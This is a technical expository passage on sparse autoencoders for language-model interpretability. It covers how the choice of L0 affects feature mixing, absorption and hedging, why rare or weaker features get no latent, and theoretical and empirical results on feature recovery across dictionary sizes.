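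An experiment in *Sparse but Wrong* suggests that setting L0 too low is worse than setting it too high. It started one SAE at an L0 of 20 and another at 2, then gradually moved both to the correct value of 11. The SAE that started at 20 learned the correct features, but the one that started at 2 kept many incorrect latents, presumably because training had favoured them at the start.

### Estimating the right L0

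Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the decoder. If two latents for perpendicular features contain shares $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$ of the same third feature, their directions overlap, with a cosine similarity of $\gamma_i\gamma_j$. They therefore calculated the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions and looked for the L0 that minimised it.

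In the 50-feature model, the minimum was at an L0 of 11, the true value. It stayed close to the true value when the features were represented in 40 dimensions, so that their directions overlapped. With only 25 latents for the 50 features, the best L0 was about 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most common features. The right L0 therefore depends on the dictionary size. Even at an L0 of 7.6, the latents mixed features because the SAE was too narrow.

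They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at many values of L0. The similarity had a clear minimum for the Llama SAEs. At layer 5 of Gemma, it was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, with the minimum somewhere in that range. In both models, the similarity rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200.

They checked this value on more than 100 classification tasks, fitting each classifier to a small number of latents. Accuracy peaked at an L0 of around 200 in both models, just before the similarity began to rise sharply. At layer 12 of Gemma, the similarity was again lowest at an L0 of around 200 for BatchTopK SAEs, but at 250 to 300 for JumpReLU SAEs.

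The agreement between two quite different measures is the best evidence for the method. But the classifiers at layer 12 could use 16 latents each, so they could score well even if no single latent was pure. Low similarity is also an imperfect sign of purity, because if a network stores related features in overlapping directions, as with the scientists considered earlier, a correct dictionary would have overlapping directions too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say the measure is better at ruling out values that are clearly too low than at finding the exact optimum, and they recommend using it with other tests.

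A single L0 may not suit every latent in an SAE. In Gemma, most decoder directions overlapped even less with typical activations at an L0 of 750 than at 200, but a separate group of large overlaps appeared. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 is too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU SAEs may handle this better because they have a separate threshold for each latent.

### Are most SAEs too sparse?

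Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0. Most of the SAEs they looked up on Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring SAEs, had an L0 below 100. They recommend 200 to 250 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

That comparison goes well beyond the experiments, which covered a few layers of two small models at one dictionary size. The SAEs on Neuronpedia come from many models and layers, and according to the paper, a narrower SAE needs a lower L0. Most of the Neuronpedia SAEs may well be too sparse, but we can't tell from their L0 alone.

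Other results favor a lower L0. In the first-letter experiments, also on Gemma 2 2B, single latents did best at an L0 of 25 to 100. Testing one latent at a time is arguably more relevant here than testing a classifier that combines 16. Absorption in Dalili and Mahdavi's BatchTopK SAEs for GPT-2 was also higher at an L0 of 240 than at 60. Neither result measures hedging, and GPT-2's activation vectors are much smaller than Gemma's, so its best L0 may be lower. But they show that raising L0 from a typical value to 200 or more can make other failures worse.

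The hedging degree doesn't settle the question either. Chanin and colleagues varied L0 from about 5 to 200 and found that only very low values increased the hedging degree, and that this effect was small compared with that of dictionary size. But the hedging degree measures what existing latents lose when new ones are added. Adding latents doesn't raise the limit on how many can fire, so mixing caused by that limit could be present both before and after latents are added and go undetected.

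More recent work uses higher L0 values without confirming which are right. *ClasSAE* (2026) compares several types of SAE at an L0 of about 380, along with one that sets its own L0, which settled at about 1,184. SAEs of this kind add latents until their combined size roughly matches that of the activation vector, on the assumption that features are nearly perpendicular. The high value gives no reason to think that 200 is too high, but the reconstruction scores reported with it cannot show whether the latents are pure. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) trains SAEs on synthetic data with adjustable correlations, so it can check latents against known features, but it cannot show what L0 a language model needs.

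No other group seems to have published a direct test of the claim. There is fairly strong evidence that a very low L0 damages SAEs for the two models in the study, but much weaker evidence that an L0 of 100 is too low in general.

### Combination, absorption and hedging compared

| | Combination | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the loss that drives it | Sparsity penalty or limit | Sparsity penalty or limit | Squared reconstruction error |
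| When it occurs | Features occur together and the SAE has room for a latent for the pair | A specific feature occurs only, or almost only, with a general one, and both have latents | Features are correlated, and the SAE has too few latents or may activate too few |
| Effect of a larger dictionary | More room for combinations | Usually more absorption | Less hedging |
| Encoder and decoder | Differ | Differ | Roughly match |
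| What the latents look like | A latent for "A and B" fires while those for A and B stay off | The general latent is silent or weak, and the specific one carries its direction | A's latent fires with or without B, and always adds or subtracts a little of B |

The last row is the most useful for diagnosis because a decoder direction containing both A and B could come from any of the three. Using a probe for each feature to check when the latent fires helps tell them apart.

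The first row is less clear-cut for TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, where the limit on active latents can affect what they learn only through the reconstruction error. In an example from *Sparse but Wrong*, A occurs alone on 40% of inputs and with B on another 40%, B never occurs alone, and an SAE with two latents may activate only one per input. With pure latents, the average squared error is 0.4. In the paper's solution, the first latent mixes A and B in a ratio of 3 to 2, which lowers the error to about 0.15, but the second latent points along B and never fires. The error would be zero if the first latent stayed pure and the second pointed along $a + b$. This solution is absorption, and squared error alone is enough to favour it when only one latent may fire.

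## Features that get no latent at all

With combination, absorption and hedging, a feature's direction still appears in the dictionary, though in the wrong latent. A feature can also be missing from the dictionary altogether, and the best-documented cause is that the feature is rare.

### Rare concepts

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. To check whether a concept had a latent, they gave the model a short phrase naming it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. The model wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, and a human rater judged whether any explanation referred specifically to the concept. A latent for mid-20th-century physicists, especially Feynman, would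 just pass, but one for mid-20th-century physicists in general would not.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. But Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest SAE.

They then compared how often a concept appears with whether it has a latent, using 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a latent, while rarely mentioned ones did not. In all four categories, larger SAEs had latents for rarer concepts. The frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent was roughly the same across categories, and was always slightly below one divided by the number of live latents,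 meaning those that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Latents | Share that never fired | Live latents | Rarest concepts with an even chance of a latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | Slightly rarer than 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | Slightly rarer than 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | Slightly rarer than 1 in 12 million tokens |

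Templeton and colleagues speculate about a link with Zipf's law, the rough regularity that the $n$th most common word in a language is about $n$ times rarer than the most common one. If concepts follow the same law, and an SAE gives its latents to the most common concepts first, then $N$ live latents cover the $N$ most common concepts, and the cutoff frequency is proportional to $1/N$. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

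A shortage of latents cannot be the whole explanation, because about 22 million latents in the largest SAE never fired in the sample even though about 40% of the boroughs had no latent. The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest, but its cutoff was only about 11 times lower. However, the count of dead latents may include some for very rare concepts, because a latent that fires once in 100 million tokens would probably not fire in a sample of 10 million.

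The test could also miss latents that exist. A borough's latent might rank sixth on the last token, or fire earlier in the phrase. A rare element might also lack a latent because the model has no separate feature for it. The SAEs' training text closely resembled the model's own, so concepts that were rare in one were also rare in the other, and the experiment cannot show whether the SAE missed the feature or the model lacks it.

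Some of these concepts may also have no latent of their own even though the SAE loses no information about them, like "triangle" in the nine-latent SAE. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which an SAE could specify by combining a latent for large cities that are not capitals with one for places in New York State.

### Stitching two autoencoders together

Leask and colleagues' stitching method can detect whether information is lost, because it checks the reconstruction instead of the labels. It adds the output of a latent from a larger SAE to the reconstruction of a smaller SAE trained on the same activations, then measures whether the error falls. If it does, the latent adds information that the smaller SAE had left out. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented most of that information, and the stitched reconstruction includes it twice.

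The arithmetic is simple. Let $r = x - \hat{x}$ be what the smaller SAE leaves unreconstructed, and let the new latent have a decoder direction $d$ of length 1 and an activation $f$. Adding it changes the squared error by

$$\|r - f d\|^2 - \|r\|^2 = f^2 - 2f\,(r \cdot d)$$

This is negative when $r \cdot d > f/2$, so the new latent helps if the smaller SAE has failed to reconstruct more than half of what that latent contributes.

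Testing every combination of latents would take far too long, so Leask and colleagues instead compared each latent in the larger SAE with the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one. With two SAEs for GPT-2 Small, of 768 and 1,536 latents, they found that latents with a cosine similarity below about 0.7 tended to lower the error, while more similar ones tended to raise it. They called the first group novel latents and the second reconstruction latents.

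They chose the threshold of 0.7 by inspecting the data, but the formula also gives a reason for it. Suppose the activation vector is $d$, and the smaller SAE reconstructs it as well as possible using one latent whose cosine similarity with $d$ is $c$. Then $r \cdot d = 1 - c^2$, which is more than half when $c$ is below 0.71. They used a threshold of 0.4 for two Gemma Scope SAEs, where several latents of the smaller SAE may together reconstruct $d$. Three mutually perpendicular latents, each with a similarity of 0.4, would already reconstruct 48% of the new latent's contribution.

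By the 0.7 rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the larger GPT-2 SAE were novel, or 43%. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure". Its nearest counterparts in the smaller SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. Leask and colleagues compared the two SAEs' mean squared errors on inputs with and without this latent active:

| SAE | Latent inactive | Latent active | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 latents | 2.225 | 2.518 | 0.293 |
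| 768 latents | 2.703 | 3.292 | 0.589 |

Both SAEs have higher error when the latent is active, so these inputs are harder in general, but the smaller SAE's error rises twice as much. Its error is 31% higher than the larger SAE's on these inputs and 21% higher on other inputs. The average over all 657 novel latents showed a similar pattern.

This is good evidence that the smaller SAE leaves information out, but 657 is not a count of missing features. If a latent combines three perpendicular features of equal strength, it has a cosine similarity of 0.58 with each of them. A smaller SAE with a latent for each feature could reconstruct the combination perfectly, but the 0.7 rule would still count the combined latent as novel. Some of the 657 may be composed latents like this, which add nothing new. The change in error would identify each of these, but the count uses only cosine similarity.

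The method can also turn one SAE into another. Leask and colleagues first added the novel latents one at a time, which raised L0. They then linked reconstruction latents to similar latents in the smaller SAE and swapped each linked group as a unit, which usually lowered L0. Both steps reduced the error on average. The researchers repeated the process to go from 768 latents to 12,288 in four stages, and found novel latents at each stage.

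Stitching can only find what a larger SAE has already learned, so it cannot show what the largest one lacks. Between 3,072 and 98,304 latents, the error of the GPT-2 SAEs fell from 1.89 to 1.14 while L0 stayed between 42 and 44, and the error was still falling at the last doubling. Either newly found features or finer versions of old ones would produce such a decline.

### Strong features crowd out weaker ones

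A feature can be common and still go without a latent if the features around it are stronger. By the formula used earlier for a rare feature that a common pair displaces, a latent for a feature of strength $s$ lowers the loss on each occurrence by

$$s^2 - \left(\lambda s - \frac{\lambda^2}{4}\right) = \left(s - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

At $\lambda = 0.2$, a feature of strength 1.1 gains 23% more from a latent than an equally common feature of strength 1. If latents are scarce, even that modest difference determines which feature gets one.

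In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) found an effect of this kind in GPT-2 Small. They used the indirect object identification task, in which the model should complete a sentence such as "When Anna and Paul reached the station, Paul handed the ticket to" with the indirect object, "Anna". Earlier researchers had worked out roughly how GPT-2 does this. It detects the repeated name, avoids it and copies the other one.

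Based on that earlier work, Makelov and colleagues had good reason to expect features for the indirect object's name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. They calculated a vector for each value of these features. The vector for "the indirect object is Anna", for example, is the average activation over sentences where that is true minus the average over all sentences. To check that the model uses these vectors, they replaced one with another and compared the model's predictions with those they got after swapping the activations directly. The predictions agreed more than 80% of the time, but for the repeated name they often agreed without any edit, so that part of the check was weak.

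Makelov and colleagues then trained SAEs on activations from these sentences alone. One attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, chooses which name to copy using an input that carries both names. Removing the information about either name from this input changed the model's preference for the right answer by about the same amount. However, the SAEs learned many latents for individual indirect objects and few for individual repeated names, across a wide range of dictionary sizes and L1 penalties. They call this feature occlusion.

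The vectors for the indirect object were slightly longer than those for the repeated name, and they suspected this was the cause. To test it, they subtracted a fraction of the indirect-object vectors from the activations and trained new SAEs. The more they subtracted, the more of the repeated names got a latent. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between strength and coverage would be, because they changed the strength and kept the sentences the same. They also reproduced occlusion in toy models.

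The repeated names may not have been missing altogether. Makelov and colleagues counted a name as found if some latent detected it with an F1 of at least 0.5. Every sentence contains one indirect object and one repeated name, just as every input in the coloured-shapes example has one colour and one shape, so an SAE could learn latents for pairs, such as "Anna, with Paul repeated". With 20 possible indirect objects, a latent for one such pair would fire on about a twentieth of the sentences that repeat "Paul", and its F1 as a detector of "Paul" would be about 0.1. The SAE would then contain information about the repeated names, but none of them would be counted as found. Stitching or comparing errors could distinguish this case from one where the SAE had lost the information.

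In either case, a feature's strength in the activations did not reliably indicate its importance for the model's answer. In the conference version, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) describe occlusion more generally as a tendency of SAEs to learn stronger features. They also report that newer types of SAE, including TopK, nearly matched the averaged vectors at editing the model's answers on this task. Their earlier SAEs had performed much worse than those vectors, so some of the failures in the 2024 experiments may be specific to L1 training.

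### Concepts outside the training text

An SAE learns from a sample of text, usually much smaller than the one its model learned from. Leask and colleagues trained their GPT-2 SAEs on 300 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would occur 0.3 times on average in a sample of that size, and would have about a 74% chance of not occurring at all. If it didn't occur, the SAE would not learn a latent for it except by accident, whatever the dictionary size or sparsity penalty.

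Templeton and colleagues point out that if a concept must appear some fixed number of times in training before an SAE learns a latent for it, then the amount of training text for larger dictionaries has to grow in proportion to the number of concepts. For example, if the number were 1,000, learning latents for concepts that occur once in 12 million tokens would take 12 billion tokens.

The sample has to contain the feature, but not every form the feature can take. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs only on text, yet a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge also fired on pictures of the bridge. Presumably the model represents the bridge along the same direction in both cases, so examples in text were enough.

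In the closest thing to a direct test, Makelov and colleagues compared their SAEs trained on indirect-object sentences with others trained on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. They could change some of the model's answers by editing two to six latents in the specialised SAEs. In the web-trained SAEs, they often had to edit 32 or more to get a noticeable effect, which was no better than with SAEs whose decoder directions they had fixed at random. The web-trained SAEs did have interpretable latents for names in their grammatical roles, of much the same kinds as the specialised SAEs had.

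This suggests that the choice of training text matters, but it doesn't cleanly test what happens when a concept is absent from that text. Web pages contain plenty of names and some sentences of this form, so the concepts were uncommon rather than missing. The two kinds of SAE also differed in sparsity, and Makelov and colleagues did not tune either thoroughly. A better test would train two copies of one SAE design, remove a single concept from the training text of one copy, and look for the corresponding latent in both. The question matters most for concepts such as harmful intent in a chat request, which ordinary web pages seldom contain in that form.

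### Tests with a known list of features

In all these cases, researchers had to argue that the network has the feature. Board games make the argument easier because the rules supply a list of facts that a good player has to track, such as whether there is a knight on a particular square. Karvonen and colleagues compared the SAE latents of a board-game model with individual facts about the board and with simple strategic configurations. There is independent evidence that models trained to predict Othello moves represent the state of the board. Makelov and colleagues object that concepts chosen by people may still not match the model's own computations. A strategic pattern with no latent might be one that the model never represents as a unit.

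In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used synthetic data, so the true features were known. They generated activation vectors in 100 dimensions from 3,200 features with random directions. About 20 features were active on each input, independently of one another. They trained four types of SAE on this data: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which trains a series of nested dictionaries together. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so it had one latent for every feature and could activate about as many latents as there were active features.

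In one version of the data, every feature was active on 1 input in 160. In the other, which they consider more realistic, the frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 to about 1 in 300,000. Every feature's strength followed the same distribution, so none was systematically stronger than the others.

| | Equal frequencies | Uneven frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Features recovered by TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
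| Features recovered by the other three | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Explained variance of the other three | About 67% | About 71% |

With equal frequencies, only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a decoder direction in the BatchTopK SAE with a cosine similarity above 0.8. With uneven frequencies, all four SAE types recovered mainly the most common features. Matryoshka found slightly more of the moderately common features but missed some of the most common ones. TopK also explained about 71% of the variance in this version, so explained variance did not distinguish an SAE that had found 43% of the features from one that had found 7%.

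All of these SAEs had enough latents for every feature, but some features still got none. Claude's largest SAE likewise missed features even though it had unused latents.

### Is the synthetic test too hard?

In principle, 100 dimensions hold enough information to identify which 20 of the 3,200 features are active. The uniqueness condition of Peng, Kleinberg and Garg concerns combinations of up to $2K$ features, here about 40, and any 40 random directions in 100 dimensions are almost certain to be linearly independent. But an SAE computes a score for each latent in a single step rather than searching through combinations, and at this density the scores are unreliable.

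Suppose an SAE had all the correct directions and scored each latent by projecting the activation vector onto its direction. If every active feature has strength 1, an active feature scores 1 on average. The other active features add noise to every score. Two random directions in 100 dimensions have a cosine similarity with a standard deviation of 0.1, so 20 active features produce noise with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{20} \times 0.1 \approx 0.45$. An inactive feature therefore scores above 1 about 1.3% of the time. About 40 of the 3,180 inactive features would do so, which is twice the number of active features. Of the 20 highest scores, only about 7 would belong to active features. A trained encoder can improve on plain projection, but it starts from a very noisy signal.

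When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions with the same number of dimensions, features and active features as the other three, which failed. Their failure here must therefore come from how they train, not from missing information in the data, so the strongest form of the objection is wrong. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active latents per input, which leaves training less freedom to settle on another solution.

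That result doesn't prove that the uneven version is solvable. An SAE sees far fewer examples of a feature that is active on 1 input in 300,000, and each example also contains about 20 other features. The result also doesn't prove that TopK's latents fire at the right times, because the experiment compared only directions. An SAE could have every direction right and still activate the wrong latents on many inputs.

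The objection does give a reason to doubt that the 7–9% figure applies to language models. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic setting, with correlated features, would only be harder, but their synthetic data are also more crowded than researchers usually assume real activations to be. For Gemma 2 2B, they trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on activations with 2,304 dimensions, mostly at an L0 of 160. If 160 is close to the true number of active features, the same calculation gives about 5 false alarms for 160 active features, compared with 40 for 20 in the synthetic data. This comparison is rough, because nobody knows the true number and the directions in a real model aren't random, but it suggests that the synthetic task is harder than the real one in at least one important respect.

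They also ran the four types on SynthSAEBench data, which has correlated features. The table gives the explained variance and the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest decoder direction.

| SAE type | Explained variance, L0 of 20 | Similarity, L0 of 20 | Explained variance, L0 of 100 | Similarity, L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
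| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

TopK again does best, and the other types again explain much of the variance but recover features poorly. All four improve when L0 rises from 20 to 100, so the poor results at 20 are probably partly due to an L0 limit that was too strict for these data.

Korznikov and colleagues nevertheless call TopK's lead an artifact of the simplified setup, because on real activations TopK SAEs with partly random weights scored nearly as well as fully trained ones. This does not follow, because their main argument is that the standard scores on real activations cannot show whether an SAE has found the true features. If so, those scores also cannot show that TopK has lost its advantage. Whether the advantage carries over to language models remains open.

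### Why explained variance hides the loss

A missing feature lowers the explained variance in proportion to its frequency times its squared strength, so missing a rare feature barely lowers it. Suppose a typical token has 50 active features of equal strength, and one feature is active once in a million tokens. That feature accounts for one part in 50 million of the variance. If an SAE lacked a million such features and reconstructed everything else perfectly, it would still explain about 98% of the variance.

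Activations in the uneven synthetic data are similarly concentrated in the common features. The most common 9% of features produce about 59% of all activations, while the rarest half produce less than 1%. An SAE that learned only the common features would explain more than half of the variance.

This cannot account for the version with equal frequencies, where three types explained about 67% of the variance and recovered almost nothing. There, the likely reason is that a large dictionary in a small space can approximate almost anything. Take any vector in 100 dimensions, along with 3,200 random directions that have nothing to do with it. The 20 directions that happen to lie closest to it have an average cosine similarity of about 0.28. If these 20 are added together, their components along the vector add up to about $20 \times 0.28 = 5.6$. Their other components point in unrelated directions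 and largely cancel, leaving a length of about $\sqrt{20 \times 0.92} \approx 4.3$. Scaled to the right length, the sum explains

$$\frac{5.6^2}{5.6^2 + 4.3^2} \approx 63\%$$

of the vector. Random directions alone, with no training of the decoder, could therefore come close to the 67% that the three SAEs reached. The effect is weaker in spaces with more dimensions, unless L0 rises too.

Measuring the error only on inputs that contain a concept, as Leask and colleagues did for "make sure", avoids some of this dilution. On those inputs, the smaller SAE's error rose by about 0.3 more than the larger SAE's. If the phrase occurred once in 10,000 tokens, that difference would change the smaller SAE's overall error of 2.7 by only 0.00003.

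## Whether larger dictionaries recover the simple features

A larger dictionary has latents for rarer features, but it also has room for more combinations of features, so it could recover the network's simple features better or worse than a smaller one. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size yields a complete list of atomic latents and that training larger SAEs is unlikely to produce one. They advise researchers to try several sizes and pick the one that suits the task. Peng and colleagues argue that larger SAEs recover more and more of the atomic features, provided that enough latents can be active on each input.

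### Why simple features should win

The theory assumes the exact form of the linear representation hypothesis given earlier, in which at most $K$ of $M$ atomic directions are active on each input. The uniqueness theorem also assumes that every set of $K$ atoms occurs in freely varying proportions.

Two features that can combine in any proportion fill a region of a plane, while a single latent can only produce points along a line. A finite number of lines can't cover that region, so no finite dictionary, however large, can describe every combination exactly with one active latent. Likewise, describing $K$ such features exactly takes at least $K$ active latents. This limit doesn't apply to the coloured shapes if every colour and shape has a fixed strength, because each pairing is then a single point and nine latents, one per pairing, are enough.

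A dictionary smaller than $M$ usually needs far more than the $2K$ active latents that the theorem sets as a minimum. For almost any choice of atomic directions in $d$ dimensions, a dictionary of size $M'$ (with $d < M' < M$) needs at least

$$1 + (d-1)\,\frac{M-M'}{M}$$

active latents on some inputs. With 3,072 dimensions, leaving out a tenth of the latents raises the requirement to about 308.

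Peng and colleagues illustrate the pressure to learn simple features with a person who looks out of the window every day and sees a tree by a sidewalk. If the person could have only a few words, "sidewalktree" would be a good one, because it replaces two words in both the vocabulary and each description. But when the person sees a tree on its own, they need a second word, "nosidewalk", to describe it as "nosidewalk sidewalktree". The vocabulary is now as large as one with "tree" and "sidewalk", and it takes two words to describe the lone tree instead of one. It also can't describe a sidewalk with no tree, because an SAE can add its latents' directions but not subtract them.

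The example does not cover a person with room for all three words, "tree", "sidewalk" and "sidewalktree". Till worried about this case, and an SAE in *Broken Latents* learned a dictionary of this kind. The theorems exclude such dictionaries because they assume that different sparse descriptions give different vectors, and here "tree" plus "sidewalk" gives the same vector as "sidewalktree". Ordinary SAE training does not enforce that assumption.

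### How common a feature has to be

A real SAE almost certainly has fewer latents than the network has features, and it reconstructs only approximately. The second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for every atom after the $m$ most common. An SAE with $m$ latents recovers atom $i$ if

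$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $m$ or $M$. A feature is therefore safe if it is common compared with everything the dictionary has to leave out. As $m$ grows, $T(m)$ shrinks, and rarer atoms pass the test.

The proof assumes that exactly $K$ atoms are active on every input, that the SAE may use up to $K$ latents, and that the SAE's error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. It also assumes that, for every pair of atoms, each occurs without the other on at least some minimum share of the inputs where it is active. If two atoms always occur together, no method that uses only the activations can separate them reliably.

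The guarantee is weak. If the atoms' frequencies fall as $1/i^2$, then $T(m)$ is about $1/m$ of the most common atom's frequency, and atom $i$ meets the theorem's condition if $i \le \sqrt{m/C}$. Even with $C = 1$, which is smaller than the proof allows, the theorem guarantees recovery of only 64 atoms for an SAE with 4,096 latents and 362 for one with 131,072. If frequencies instead follow Zipf's law, as Templeton and colleagues speculated, and the network has ten times as many atoms as the SAE has latents, the total frequency of the left-out atoms is more than twice that of the most common atom, so the theorem doesn't guarantee recovery of any atoms.

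SAEs did much better than this in simulations. Peng and colleagues generated data from 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions, with eight active at a time, and trained TopK SAEs of several sizes with $k$ set to eight. At one realistic spread of frequencies, for about 95% of the latents in each smaller SAE, every larger SAE had a latent that fired on nearly the same inputs. This share fell sharply when $k$ was far too low.

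Good recovery also depends on whether training finds one of the good dictionaries. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports on 200 SAEs trained on synthetic data with nested features. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered the full dictionary, and most features had no match. These results do not contradict the theorem, because the SAEs had a sparsity penalty instead of a fixed limit of $K$.

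### Parents and children

Hierarchies violate the condition that each atom sometimes occurs without each other atom. For example, a word that starts with "ab" always starts with "a". Peng and colleagues prove separately that, for families with one parent feature and two children, a large enough SAE has a latent that fires whenever the parent is present and other latents that fire for each child. The theorem does not establish the latents' exact directions.

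The theorem seems to rule out absorption because of the strengths it assumes for the parent and child features. With absorption, the parent's latent has to supply the parent's strength minus a share of the child's, and an activation cannot be negative. Peng and colleagues let the child be stronger than the parent, so absorption would cause errors. In the toy data of Chanin and colleagues, the two were equally strong and absorption caused no errors. The theorem's relevance to absorption depends on which assumption fits first letters in a language model, and nobody seems to have measured that.

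### Which latents survive

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, which lets a search system find texts with similar meanings. They trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on about 90 million texts. The limit $k$ was 32 for SAEs with up to 4,096 latents, 64 for larger ones with up to 32,768, and 128 for the two largest.

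If small SAEs recover the most common atoms, the latents for those atoms should reappear in every larger SAE. The table gives the share of directions with a one-to-one match in all larger SAEs, at a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The last column gives the share with a match in a second Gemini SAE of the same size, trained from a different random start.

| Latents | Gemini, in all larger SAEs | Nemotron, in all larger SAEs | Gemini, same size and different seed |
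|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59% | 51% | 92% |
| 4,096 | 73% | 69% | 87% |
| 32,768 | 48% | 39% | 54% |

The match rate of about 70% at 4,096 latents is impressive, because unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions almost never have a similarity of 0.7. It is hard to reconcile with the view that every broad latent splits as the dictionary grows. At 32,768 latents, though, nearly half the directions have no match even in another SAE of the same size. The recovery principle allows for this, since it covers only the most common atoms, but the missing matches mean that a large part of a large dictionary depends on the random seed.

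Common latents did survive more often. With 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen survivor was more common than a randomly chosen non-survivor 80–82% of the time for Gemini and 82–92% for Nemotron. Frequency mattered much less in a study of token activations. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70m, a small language model, and tested which latents reappeared under other seeds. A randomly chosen latent that reappeared was more common than one that didn't just 61% of the time. For GPT-2 Small, the figure was 49%, no better than chance. The study excluded latents that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.3 million tokens, and frequency might matter most among these rare latents. It also compared seeds rather than dictionary sizes. Even with these limitations, its results do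 not show frequency having the central role that the recovery principle gives it.

Lim and colleagues found that a latent's distance from its nearest neighbours in the dictionary predicted stability better. Contrary to their expectation, latents whose ten nearest neighbours were close were more likely to reappear than isolated ones. Anyone who thinks crowded latents are unstable combinations would expect the opposite too, but a combination can be stable if the same cause leads every SAE to learn it.

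This also limits the survival test. "The" in mathematical prose, for example, might have a latent in every SAE with 4,096 or more latents because it is common, whether or not the network has a feature for it. Survival is evidence that a latent is not an accident of training, but much weaker evidence that it is atomic.

The second test changed the training texts instead of the size. Across five training sets, pairs of SAEs with 16,384 latents shared 26–59% of their directions. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variation, shared at most 15%, with a median of 1%. One of the five sets contains the other four, which presumably raises the share for some pairs. PCA is also a weak baseline, because its later components can rotate freely when several directions vary by similar amounts. But latents that were common in both sets were again most likely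 to match, as the theory predicts.

### The "a" latent that comes back

For the third test, Peng and colleagues looked for both levels of known hierarchies: first letters and two-letter prefixes of 200,000 English words, the continents and countries of about 69,000 cities, and six ranks of classification for about 123,000 species. For each category, they chose the single latent and threshold that worked best on half of the data and scored it on the other half. At every level, the average F1 was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. (The city test needed some help. The SAEs could not reliably detect continents until the texts asked which continent the city was in.)

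The prefix "a" shows how a latent can disappear and return. The table follows the best Gemini latent for words starting with "a" and gives the share of words it fires on for each of four two-letter prefixes.

| Latents | $k$ | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

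The SAE with 2,048 latents has separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", and the general latent mostly stays off where they fire, as in absorption. The "ab" latent's direction contains a good deal of "a". The largest SAE still has the specific latents, but its general latent fires on nearly everything again.

Peng and colleagues explain this with what they call molecules, latents whose directions are sums of atoms. Suppose a family has the features "pet", "cat" and "dog", and every pet is one or the other:

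| Latents available to the family | Best directions | Does one latent fire on every pet? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × pet + cat + dog | Yes |
| 2 | pet + cat, pet + dog | No |
| 3 | pet, cat, dog | Yes |

The third solution needs two active latents per input and the second needs only one, so a tight limit on active latents can keep an SAE at the second solution even when it has latents to spare. When Peng and colleagues retrained SAEs with 512, 4,096 and 32,768 latents at $k = 128$, the dip disappeared. In the original series, $k$ rose with dictionary size, so the return of "a" may be due more to the looser limit than to the larger dictionary. Peng and colleagues similarly conclude that overly tight sparsity may be the main cause of splitting.

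But a looser limit did not help everywhere. At 4,096 latents, raising $k$ from 32 to 128 reduced the share of Gemini directions found in every larger SAE from 73% to 59%, and the Nemotron share from 69% to 64%. In the theorem, the right limit is $K$ at every dictionary size, because $K$ is a property of the network. In practice, small dictionaries seem to do better with a lower limit, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found in their toy models. Lim and colleagues also found that the share of stable latents fell as $k$ rose, from 64% at $k = 64$ to 56% at 128 and 3% at 256, although most latents at 256 hardly ever fired.

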